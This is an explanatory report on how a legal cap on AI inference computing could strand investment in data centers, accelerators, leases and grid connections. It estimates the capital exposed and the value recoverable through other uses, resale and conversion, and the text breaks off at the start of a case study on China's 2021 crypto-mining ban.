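# Stranded data-center and accelerator investment under a binding limit on AI serving

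## What is a limit on AI serving, and when does it strand capital?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models need computing for training and for serving. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text, images and other data until the model's internal settings give useful results. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests. A developer trains a model once, apart from later refinements, and then serves it for as long as customers want it, so the computing needed for serving grows with use. In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic expected that training the most advanced models would take 5-gigawatt data centers by 2028, while serving would need a broad network of data centers around the United States.

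Databases and websites typically run on general-purpose chips called central processing units. AI runs mostly on accelerators, chips specialized for its arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations per second. Much of this equipment belongs to the largest cloud and data-center operators, known as hyperscalers, which are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators and rely heavily on debt. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimate 2026 spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion.

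Much of that money is a bet that demand for serving will keep growing. A serving limit, meaning a legal ceiling on the computing used for serving, could make that bet fail. No such ceiling appears to be in force anywhere as of December 2026. The nearest thing may be the "de-facto licensing regime" for American models that MacCarthy (2026) describes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. But licensing a model differs from rationing the chips that run it, and talks between the US and China on AI governance were still to come when MacCarthy wrote in July.

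### What counts as stranded

Stranded value is the fall in an asset's value that the limit causes, after subtracting what the owner recovers by reselling the asset or putting it to another use, and before any compensation. It is different from a company's failure to grow as it had hoped.

Suppose a company owns one data center and plans a second. The first cost $1 billion and is worth $1 billion while it can serve AI models. If a limit ends that business and the best remaining use is worth $400 million, the stranded value is $600 million. The second data center would also cost $1 billion. Before the limit arrives, the managers expect it to be worth $1.1 billion once it is running, and they have paid only a nonrefundable $50 million deposit on transformers. When the limit arrives, they drop the plan and lose the deposit, less whatever another buyer will pay for their place in the queue. They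 can spend the other $950 million on something else.

The managers also lose the $100 million gain they were hoping for. The share price would probably fall, but no existing asset has lost its value. Exposed capital therefore includes money already spent plus commitments that the company cannot cancel without payment. In the example, this comes to $1.05 billion, compared with $2 billion of announced investment. Commitments can be large even before construction starts. If the company had signed a non-cancellable 15-year lease on the second building, the rent would already count as exposed.

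### When a limit leaves chips idle

A serving limit can be law and change nothing. It binds only if it sits below what the market would otherwise use. Three quantities, all in the same unit, settle how much equipment it idles: the serving capacity K that owners have installed or irrevocably ordered, the amount of serving D that customers would buy, and the ceiling L. Without a limit, the smaller of K and D is in use. The limit therefore idles

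min(K, D) − L

if that number is positive, and nothing if it is not. Some invented cases:

| Capacity K | Demand D | Ceiling L | Idle because of the limit | Idle anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 130 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 30 |

If demand is only 90 or 70, some chips would sit idle even without a limit, so the limit does not cause those losses. Any estimate of stranded value therefore depends on an assumption about how the AI boom would have gone without the limit.

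The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) that demand for tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure a model's work) was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. If that continues, customers will use whatever capacity exists, and any ceiling below installed capacity will idle chips from the first day. The faster growth in demand makes the cases with a demand of 130 look more realistic than the one with 70, though it does not prove that demand already exceeds supply.

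Idle capacity is also an imperfect measure of lost value. When a ceiling makes serving scarce, the price of serving rises, and companies still allowed to serve earn extra income, which economists call a scarcity rent. One company may own the 20 idle units while another earns the rent.

### The forms a limit can take

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute proposes two limits that would apply to each AI system separately. No output of a model could draw on more than 10^27 total operations, including training, and no system could run faster than 10^20 operations per second. Aguirre equates 10^18 operations per second with roughly 1,000 H100s doing inference, so the speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at full speed.

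How much hardware the limit would idle depends on what counts as one system. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* define the rate as the computing that goes into the next output in a series, divided by the time between outputs, counting only operations that could have changed the output. Answers to two customers' unrelated questions do not depend on each other, so on this reading each conversation counts separately, and a company could run millions side by side. There would have to be clear reason to think the conversations independent, since Aguirre would presume otherwise. The limit would then restrict enormous teams of connected AI agents working on one problem, but hardly any ordinary serving.

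But Aguirre also gives a shortcut for a single network serving at a steady rate, which is to treat the rate as about the total speed of the cluster that runs it. The cap would be far tighter if a regulator applied this to a company's whole fleet. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts Google's holdings at roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and a cap of 100,000 is about 3% of that. Applying the cap to each network separately better fits Aguirre's purpose of preventing a runaway to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). But the two readings differ so much that investors would want the definition settled before they worried about the number. Companies might also choose to stay well under the cap, because Aguirre would exempt developers from strict liability (liability for harm regardless of fault) if their systems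 stay below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, or about 10,000 H100s per system.

A ceiling on electric power would limit construction instead. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a 2026 post on the blog Continuations, the venture investor Albert Wenger proposes a deal between the United States and China on how many gigawatts of additional data centers can be built. Other nations could build more to serve their own populations because they are far behind. Wenger thinks inspectors could enforce the deal because gigawatt sites are visible from space and have unmistakable heat signatures.

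Data centers already running would keep operating under such a deal. Investors would lose money on land, grid connections, half-finished buildings and chips ordered for sites that never open, though an exemption for projects under construction would reduce those losses. Gigawatts are also a loose measure of serving, because an owner who replaces old chips with ones that do more operations per watt can serve more users on the same power. The ceiling would therefore slow the growth of serving without stopping it.

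Wenger argues that AI companies would benefit, because businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do and revenue would have time to catch up. Wenger gives no figures for this argument, and it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding on token demand. Wenger also expects a stock market correction. Much of such a correction would reflect lost expectations of growth, as in the example above, and only part would be stranded value.

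Governments could also limit chip production. The think tank CNAS (2026) found in May that chip manufacturing was replacing power as the tightest constraint on new AI computing, so even a modest cut in output would quickly limit how much computing could be added. Accelerators already in use would keep running when the rule began. The first losses would fall on chip factories, their suppliers, and data halls still waiting for equipment. Over time, though, a cap on output also limits the installed stock. If factories may make P chips a year and each chip lasts T years, the stock settles at P × T. With 2 million chips a year and a five-year life (again invented numbers), that is 10 million chips. If owners have built buildings and power lines for 15 million, a third of the space ends up empty.

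The bluntest limit is a ceiling on total serving, which neither Aguirre nor Wenger requests. Some of Aguirre's mechanisms could enforce one. For example, chips could carry a meter that permits a licensed amount of inference and then stops them until a regulator renews permission. Even a freeze at the current level could strand equipment, because hardware already on order would still arrive. Suppose owners run 100 units of capacity and have irrevocably ordered 40 more, and customers would have used all of it. A freeze at 100 would then leave 40 units idle, and owners would presumably switch off their oldest and least efficient chips first. A cut to 50 would idle 90 of the 140 units. The unit of measurement also matters, because better software could produce more answers under a ceiling on operations but not under a ceiling on answers.

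### What the proposed agreements would allow

The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in 2025.

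Serving would continue. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership and do permitted work, such as running existing versions of ChatGPT. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. For American chips, the drafters mention eminent domain, the government's power to take property for public purposes if it pays the owner.

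This draft therefore does not limit serving, but it could strand serving capital indirectly. The coalition's governing council could cap yearly chip production at a level that replaces aging chips and permits "modest expansion for approved applications". Where inspectors could not rule out prohibited work, owners would have to power off their hardware, possibly until monitoring technology matured. That could be expensive because, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, an AI chip lasts only a few years. If it lasts five, a year powered off uses up a fifth of its life. Resale would also be harder because every transfer would need approval, with a presumption in favor of buyers in member states and against all others.

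The coalition could also restrict the speed of chips, or of the connections between them, to prevent serving hardware from being used for training. This need not hurt serving much. The Alignment Forum post on slowing AI training estimates that Google's text traffic in 2025 came to about 20 kilobytes per second of input for each rack of roughly 100 H100-equivalents, so a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would just about spare current serving. Training needs far more bandwidth, so companies would have little use for the fast networking they bought for training clusters, even where they could reuse the chips.

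A serving limit would also raise the price of serving by making it scarce, whereas a training ban would lower it, because many of the chips that developers had reserved for training would move to serving and compete with those already there. Income per chip could then fall even if every chip were in use, more so if customers lost interest in models that no longer improved. The IFP, a US think tank, has proposed making this shift deliberately. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, policy would steer computing power away from that research and towards two permitted uses, one of which is inference and new applications.

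It is less certain that MIRI's authors would still leave serving alone. They write that if a model capable of catastrophic harm through inference already exists, governments must control inference as well as training, and that this would take "more invasive measures". They chose a lighter approach because they judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through their ordinary operation, but models have advanced a great deal since then.

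The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a different plan in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, "Plan A", a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement sets no rules for serving. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself, gives a fuller account in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In his account, the two governments would trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", that each side could audit. Existing companies would continue to train models and sell access to them, under a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together.

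Plan A thus restricts what the models can do and where they run, but not the quantity of serving, which grows enormously in the scenario. Alexander describes a citizens' dividend pegged to computing power that climbs from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 as production rises. Owners would still bear some costs. Chips that move to a whitesite keep earning, but the buildings they leave may not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, data centers would have to be very secure against cyberattack to pass inspection, and buyers would need government permission to resell chips.

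Such a deal might not last. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50%. Similar odds for a serving limit would matter more to some owners than to others, because a building or grid connection may still be worth having after a repeal in 2035, while an accelerator bought in 2026 will be scrap by then.

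## How much capital depends on forecasts of AI serving demand?

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $210 billion on chips, buildings, power equipment and other long-lived assets, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up this capital expenditure from the companies' quarterly results. By its count, they spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of the year and expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year.

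| Company | Spent in third quarter of 2026 | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said "We still have demand that exceeds supply", as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

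Amazon, Alphabet and others have told investors to expect more spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars. *Moody's: Six US Cloud Providers' AI Spending May Exceed $1 Trillion Next Year* (Jiemian News, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the rating agency expects more than $1 trillion in 2027, but its total also includes Oracle and CoreWeave.

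Totals for a single year can also differ by more than $100 billion. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of $670 billion for 2026 is below the companies' current forecasts, perhaps because the companies raised them during the year. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects more than $800 billion, partly because his total includes Oracle.

Leases cause some of the confusion. Under a finance lease, a tenant pays for an asset over most of its useful life, so accountants treat the lease much like a purchase on credit. The $78.7 billion for Amazon includes such leases, but Amazon's forecast of $220 billion covers only cash spending. Neither figure includes ordinary rent. A company can also keep most of a building's cost out of its capital expenditure by letting someone else own the building. Meta, for instance, holds only 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected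 cost of $41 billion, and will lease them when they open.

Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's third-quarter spending, and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and delivery.

Some of these companies now invest more cash than their operations generate. Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Over the past year, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion less than it invested. More of the money therefore comes from outside investors, who are also betting on future demand.

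### What a gigawatt costs

Data-center companies usually measure a data center's size in electric power. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance scholar at Columbia Business School, estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt (GW) costs about $41 billion: $28 billion for computing equipment, $11 billion for buildings with their cooling and electrical systems, and $2 billion for extra power infrastructure, such as substations and grid connections.

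These figures scale up an estimate for a 200-megawatt campus, one-fifth the size, that costs $8.2 billion. Cooling and other overheads use about a sixth of the power, leaving 167 megawatts for the computers. A rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs draws about 142 kilowatts, so the campus can power roughly 1,170 racks, or 84,000 GPUs. At about $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, more than half the price of the campus. Storage, other networking and the remaining hardware bring the total for computing equipment to $5.6 billion.

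Alphabet's spending has a similar mix. About 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The other 35% went to data centers, whose parts last between seven and 40 years. Most of the capital in a new campus is therefore in the equipment that loses value fastest. If a company spreads the cost of $28 billion of equipment evenly over six years, it records about $4.7 billion of depreciation a year, whether or not anyone uses the chips.

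The estimate is for a campus designed for training. A serving site might need less of the expensive networking that connects thousands of chips, but it might also have to be closer to users, on land that costs more. These differences probably affect a rough total less than the price of chips, which both kinds of site need.

### How firm is the $10.3 trillion projection?

Van Nieuwerburgh projects that American companies will complete 183 GW of data centers by 2032 and another 118 GW later, requiring $10.3 trillion of investment over 2025–2032. That investment would average 3.6% of US gross domestic product a year, a larger share than in the booms that built the country's railroads, highways and telephone networks.

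Multiplying 183 GW by $41 billion per GW gives only $7.5 trillion. The rest would have to come from rising costs and from early work on projects that open after 2032. Xu reports in *The Largest Investment Boom in History* (in Chinese) that Van Nieuwerburgh assumes the cost of a campus rises by about 4% a year.

Van Nieuwerburgh's projection counts planned projects, including ones that nobody has yet funded. EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026) explains that many planned projects have no completion date, and that the projection includes half of their capacity. That discount is sensible for projects that may never be built, but the choice of half is a judgment, and a different fraction would greatly change the total.

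Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the cost of a 200 GW buildout at $8.2 trillion in a March draft and $10.3 trillion in a September draft. The October version lowered the cost to nearly $9 trillion while raising the capacity completed by 2032 to 188 GW. Neither it nor the September draft explains the change. EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026) reports a figure from the rating agency S&P of more than $7 trillion over 2025–30, which covers spending on AI and data centers by six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX.

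None of these totals measures exposed capital. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, the United States had about 50 GW of data centers of all kinds and another 36 GW under construction. If all 36 GW were AI campuses, they would cost about $1.5 trillion to finish and equip. Most of the 183 GW was still only planned at that point, though some had opened and builders have started more since.

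### Money spent and money promised

The five largest companies (the four in the table and Oracle) spent more than $400 billion in 2025, by Van Nieuwerburgh's count. The four in the table spent another $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, bringing the total to more than $900 billion in 21 months. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending over their whole history at more than $2 trillion, but this includes servers they scrapped years ago.

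The companies' future commitments are now larger than their recent spending. Moody's put the five companies' AI-related obligations that do not appear on their balance sheets at $2.8 trillion in September 2026, up from $350 billion in 2023, according to All-Weather Media's *Moody's warns of AI credit risks* (2026). Leases on data centers that do not exist yet account for more than $1 trillion of this, up from $662 billion a year earlier. Purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy goods or services later, account for another $1.57 trillion, and guarantees for $137 billion. Moody's cautions that not all of the $2.8 trillion will turn into cash payments.

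These lease commitments have grown since. In November, Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, reviewed the same five companies' latest filings and found about $1.3 trillion of leases signed but not yet started. Meta's total rose by 27.5% in one quarter and Alphabet's by 53.2%. Microsoft's leases have start dates as late as fiscal 2034, and Meta's as late as 2036.

The $1.3 trillion is a sum of future payments with no discounting, so it overstates what they are worth today. Suppose a building opens three years from now, and its tenant then owes $1 billion at the end of each year for 15 years. The tenant would report $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 6%, those payments are worth about $8.2 billion today. If all the leases looked like this one, the $1.3 trillion would be worth about $700 billion today.

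The tenant also pays nothing until the landlord hands over a finished building with power. If a ceiling on electric power stops a building from opening, the tenant may never owe rent, and the landlord is left with a half-finished building. If governments cap serving instead, the landlord can still finish the building, and the tenant owes rent on space it may not need. Sean advises investors to check each company's leases for conditions and carve-outs, which could change either result.

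Purchase commitments are harder to interpret. Alphabet alone had $924.4 billion of them at the end of September (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). They cover chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, which a serving limit would not affect. Alphabet also sells TPU systems to other companies, so some of the hardware it has ordered may be for customers' data centers.

These commitments overlap with next year's capital expenditure. If a company orders $10 billion of chips in 2026 for delivery in 2027, the order is a purchase commitment in 2026 and capital expenditure in 2027. Adding Moody's $1.57 trillion to the $1 trillion that the companies may spend in 2027 would therefore count those chips twice.

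Guarantees can overlap with other companies' debts in the same way. Alphabet has promised $98.5 billion in guarantees and backstops to pay for other companies' data centers and power equipment if the main payers stop. The landlord's building, the tenant's rent and Alphabet's backstop may all concern the same asset, so adding them together could count the same loss more than once.

### How a forecast becomes a contract

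Suppose an AI developer expects its users to need another gigawatt of serving capacity in 2029. It signs a multi-year contract to buy that capacity from a cloud company. The cloud company adds the promised payments to its backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. It then leases a building that will open in 2029 and orders chips to fill it. The landlord uses the lease to borrow most of the cost of construction, and the chipmaker reserves space at a factory.

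By 2027, all of these companies have made binding commitments based on one forecast about users in 2029. If governments announce a serving limit in 2028, the companies are still bound by them, even though the gigawatt of capacity has not yet served any users.

AI developers often go through a hyperscaler because lenders trust it more. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported such large projects alone. The hyperscalers have strong ratings, so a lease with one reassures a lender who might refuse the developer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that the largest developers were planning infrastructure that would cost far more than their current profits, but its study of Anthropic concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

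Backlogs have grown quickly. Google Cloud's was $155 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion*. A year later Alphabet reported a backlog of $567.7 billion for the whole company, probably most of it from the cloud business.

Alphabet's purchase commitments and leases that haven't started total about $1.05 trillion. Its backlog, the amount customers have contracted to pay it, would cover only a little over half of that, even if Alphabet had no other costs. The comparison is rough, because the payments fall due at different times and Google needs many of the chips for its own products. But it suggests that a large part of Alphabet's commitments depends on sales it has yet to make and on its own forecasts of how much people will use Google's AI.

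The reliability of a backlog also depends on its customers. There seems to be no public total for how much of the hyperscalers' combined backlog comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both would have less to sell under a serving limit, so they might struggle to pay several cloud companies at once. If one developer accounted for 10% of Alphabet's backlog, its contracts would be worth about $57 billion. Rijo notes that Alphabet's backlog also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. A contract with a partly owned company is less independent evidence of demand than one with an unrelated buyer.

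Companies also build on forecasts alone, which don't oblige customers to buy anything. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta expects to cut the cost of running its Muse AI more than tenfold within a year, and then to make a profit once revenue catches up.

*The 4 trillion dollar AI data center debt wave*, a post on the investor Tom Tunguz's blog, calculates that lenders need annual revenue to rise from roughly $150 billion to $1.35 trillion in five years, or by 55% a year. Some cloud businesses are growing at about that rate or faster. According to Chittum, revenue rose 48% in the latest quarter at Microsoft's Azure and more than doubled at Google Cloud. But these figures include ordinary cloud services, and five years is a long time to sustain such growth. If a limit froze the volume of serving, nearly all the growth would have to come from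 higher prices or more valuable uses of the same computing.

### How much of the capital is for serving?

No public figure for 2026 appears to show how companies divide their AI computing between serving, training and research. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft assumes that training takes up 70% of a campus's capacity, but only to calculate equipment costs. The 70% is not a measurement of how companies use their chips.

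Companies can also switch chips between training and serving, so a cluster might train a model in the spring and serve it in the autumn. A data center's location hints at its use, since training can happen far from users while serving often benefits from being near them. But plenty of serving can tolerate a short delay, so a remote site may be used for either.

The amount of capital under the limit also depends on whether a treaty counts developers' internal use of their models as serving. Developers run finished models to write training data, test new versions and help their own staff, and the chips do much the same work as when they answer a customer. Counting this use would raise the serving share and put more capital under the limit.

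Because data are lacking, the table below gives an illustrative range for the five largest American companies. Several of its inputs are guesses.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure from January 2025 to September 2026 | $0.9 trillion |
| Leases signed but not started, at today's value | $0.7 trillion |
| Purchase commitments | $1.6 trillion |
| Total | $3.2 trillion |
| Three-quarters of the total, assumed to be binding and for AI | $2.4 trillion |
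| Amount for serving, if the share is one-third | $0.8 trillion |
| Amount for serving, if the share is one-half | $1.2 trillion |
| Amount for serving, if the share is two-thirds | $1.6 trillion |

The estimate deducts a quarter of the total to cover warehouses, video rights, ordinary cloud servers, wear on equipment, and orders that the companies could cancel. The deduction might well need to be larger, because the companies do not publish the terms of most orders. The estimate excludes guarantees to avoid counting the same buildings twice. Each ten-percentage-point change in the serving share shifts the estimate by $240 billion, so better data on how companies use their chips would improve it more than another three months of spending figures.

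The table also leaves out a lot of capital. CoreWeave and other neoclouds own accelerators, as do SpaceX and companies in China, and chipmakers and utilities have built factories and power plants to supply them all. The worldwide total is therefore higher, though adding a neocloud's chips to a hyperscaler's contract to rent them would count the same asset twice.

The serving share also understates how much of the money depends on demand for serving. Developers pay for training largely because they expect to sell access to the resulting models. If a limit capped those sales, a new training run would bring in less revenue, and developers would pay less for training chips. A training cluster could then lose value even if the law did not restrict training. On this broader view, most of the $2.4 trillion depends on forecasts of serving demand, whatever share of the chips is used for serving.

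## What else could idle chips and data centers be used for?

An accelerator that is no longer allowed to serve users can still train models, run scientific simulations or be kept as a spare. How much its owner recovers depends on how many other owners want the same uses at the same time, and on how long the asset lasts. Accelerators make up most of the cost of a new campus and age faster than its other assets, so their value in other uses matters most.

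### How fast accelerators lose value

Companies spread the cost of their servers over an estimated useful life. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collected the estimates from the latest annual reports:

| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Cut some from six to five in 2025, adding $1.4 billion to that year's depreciation |
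| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in 2025, removing $2.9 billion |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five in 2023 |

On the same day, Amazon shortened its estimates of how long its equipment would remain useful and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the change to faster technological development, particularly in AI. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry.

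Some critics think even five years is too long an estimate of a GPU's life. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise, interviewed in *Data center financing* (Hughes, 2026), thinks GPUs might last only about three years. He adds that Nvidia and AMD push down the resale value of old chips by releasing new ones every year. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* cites a warning from The Economist that big technology companies could lose $2–4 trillion in value if chips last only one or two years.

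Rental prices in 2026 support the longer lives. A one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and some customers renewed old contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier. By late November, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and the newer B200 for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These figures come from different indices, which can differ widely. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge* (2026) put H100 transactions at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53.

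CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for the A100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

Resale prices are harder to establish. JRJ's *New Data Show Used Nvidia B200s at 158% of Launch Price* (2026, in Chinese), citing figures from the analytics company Silicon Data, reports that A100s and H100s are also worth far more than three- or five-year depreciation schedules imply. But Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) put used A100s at $2,800–4,500 in April, against $10,000–15,000 new in 2023. That is about 30% of the original price after three years, when a five-year schedule would leave 40%. Laurent's *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) reports asking prices from $2,000 to $7,800. A unit that a dealer vouches for costs more than one from an online auction, and most large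 private sales are unpublished.

All of these prices reflect a shortage, and they can fall quickly without any law causing it, as H100 rental prices did. H100s rented for $4.70 to more than $8 an hour when they were new, but about $2 by October 2024, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*.

### Other work for the chips

Training is the obvious alternative if the limit doesn't cover it. The same chips can be used for both, and SemiAnalysis finds that H100s are still among the best value for some training. Conversion costs little if the chips are already in a large cluster with fast connections. Chips in small serving sites would need new networking or have to be moved.

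Owners of idle chips would all switch them to other uses at once, which would push down rents. Suppose serving and training each use half of the world's accelerators, and a limit idles 40% of the serving chips. If their owners all switch to training, the supply of training chips rises by 40%.

The resale value of a chip then falls by a larger percentage than its rent, because running costs stay the same. Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the operating cost of a rack of 72 GPUs at $240,000–410,000 a year, or roughly 40 to 65 cents per GPU-hour. If an H100 costs about 50 cents an hour to run and rents for $2.95, the owner keeps $2.45. If the rent halves, the owner keeps about 98 cents, so the chip loses 60% of its value. It would still be worth running, so the surplus would not disappear quickly.

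Scientific computing could use some of the idle chips, but it is a small market. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2024, has about 44,000 accelerators and cost around $600 million. A 200-megawatt AI campus holds 84,000 accelerators. Many simulations also need double-precision arithmetic, which carries about 16 significant digits. The H100 is good at it, but Nvidia removed most of that ability from the B300 to make room for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, and Google's TPUs were never designed for it.

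Accelerators are of little use for ordinary cloud work, though they can render film scenes and speed up some data analysis. They are also used on a huge scale to rank advertisements and videos, but a treaty might count that as serving.

Owners could also keep idle chips as spares. Suppose a company owns 140 chips, is allowed to run 100, and each chip lasts five years in use. The 40 spares let it put off buying replacements for two years. If the price of the same performance falls by 25% a year, a spare that goes into service after five years saves the company 24% of today's price, or about 18% after discounting at 6% a year. Spares would be worth more if the treaty also restricted chip production, and less under a ceiling on power, because owners would then want the most efficient chips they could get.

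### Why the resale market could disappear

A used-chip market needs buyers who can use the chips in ways their owners can't. The market has grown quickly, and in July 2026 the trading platform Compute Exchange opened a market for used H100s and A100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). But most of these buyers want to serve or train AI models. A worldwide limit on serving would still leave the buyers who want to train models. If the limit also covered training, the only remaining uses would be science, rendering and spare parts, which are far too small to absorb the surplus.

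A ban on transfers would also remove buyers. The highest bidders for idle chips would probably be in countries outside the treaty, and the MIRI draft sets a presumption against selling to them. Export controls already split the market this way, so owners who cannot legally ship to China do not benefit from higher prices there. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that A100 servers in China tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after the crackdown. A server usually holds eight A100s, so that is about $10,000 per chip, at least twice what Standard Mobile Company's figures suggest they sold for elsewhere.

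A transfer ban could leave a company with idle chips that someone else would pay well for. Approved sales between treaty members would reduce this problem, but all members would be under the same limit.

### Networking, buildings and grid connections

Networking equipment, which Amazon and Meta depreciate over about the same period as servers, varies in how easily it can be reused. Standard Ethernet switches and optical cables can move to an ordinary cloud data center for little more than the cost of removing, testing and shipping them. The copper links inside a rack of 72 GPUs are useless without the GPUs, and few buyers outside AI and supercomputing want InfiniBand, the specialized network that connects the servers in many training clusters.

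Data-center buildings last decades, although their cooling and electrical systems wear out sooner. Their design also limits how they can be reused. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, a conventional rack uses 5–10 kilowatts and needs only air cooling, while an AI rack uses 80–120 kilowatts or more and needs liquid cooling. An AI hall converted to conventional racks would therefore run out of floor space well before it ran out of power.

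The 200-megawatt campus in the earlier cost estimate has about 1,170 AI racks. Suppose the owner could replace them with three times as many ordinary racks, each using 10 kilowatts. The new racks would use only 35 megawatts, about a fifth of the power available to the computers. An ordinary data center of that size, including overheads, would cost roughly $460 million, compared with $2.2 billion for the AI buildings.

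There is little evidence on the cost of converting AI data centers to other uses, because most recent conversions have been to AI. In 2024, CoreWeave agreed to pay about $300 million to convert about 200 megawatts of Core Scientific's Bitcoin-mining space, or $1.5 million per megawatt. At that price, conversion would cost the owner in the example about $60 million and leave a building worth about $400 million, 18% of its original cost. The owner might do better by keeping the liquid cooling and leasing to a company that still trains models. The building would be worth less as a warehouse, because most of the money went into electrical and cooling equipment that a warehouse doesn't need.

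A grid connection is probably the easiest part to reuse. Substations and large transformers commonly last 30 years or more, and Van Nieuwerburgh finds that securing grid capacity and permits can take several years. Core Scientific's mining sites were valuable to CoreWeave mainly because they already had power. A factory or battery operator could also use a connection, sometimes after changing the voltage equipment and renegotiating with the utility. But the buyer has to locate at the site. A gigawatt connection near a city could attract several users, while one in a remote area might go unused for years before a single large factory took it. Connections would also be less scarce if AI companies stopped competing for power.

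### Four cases of stranded equipment

#### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities shut down Bitcoin mining, in which machines compete to solve numerical puzzles and earn new coins. Most of these machines can't be used for anything else. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of worldwide mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July, and that worldwide mining fell by 38% in June.

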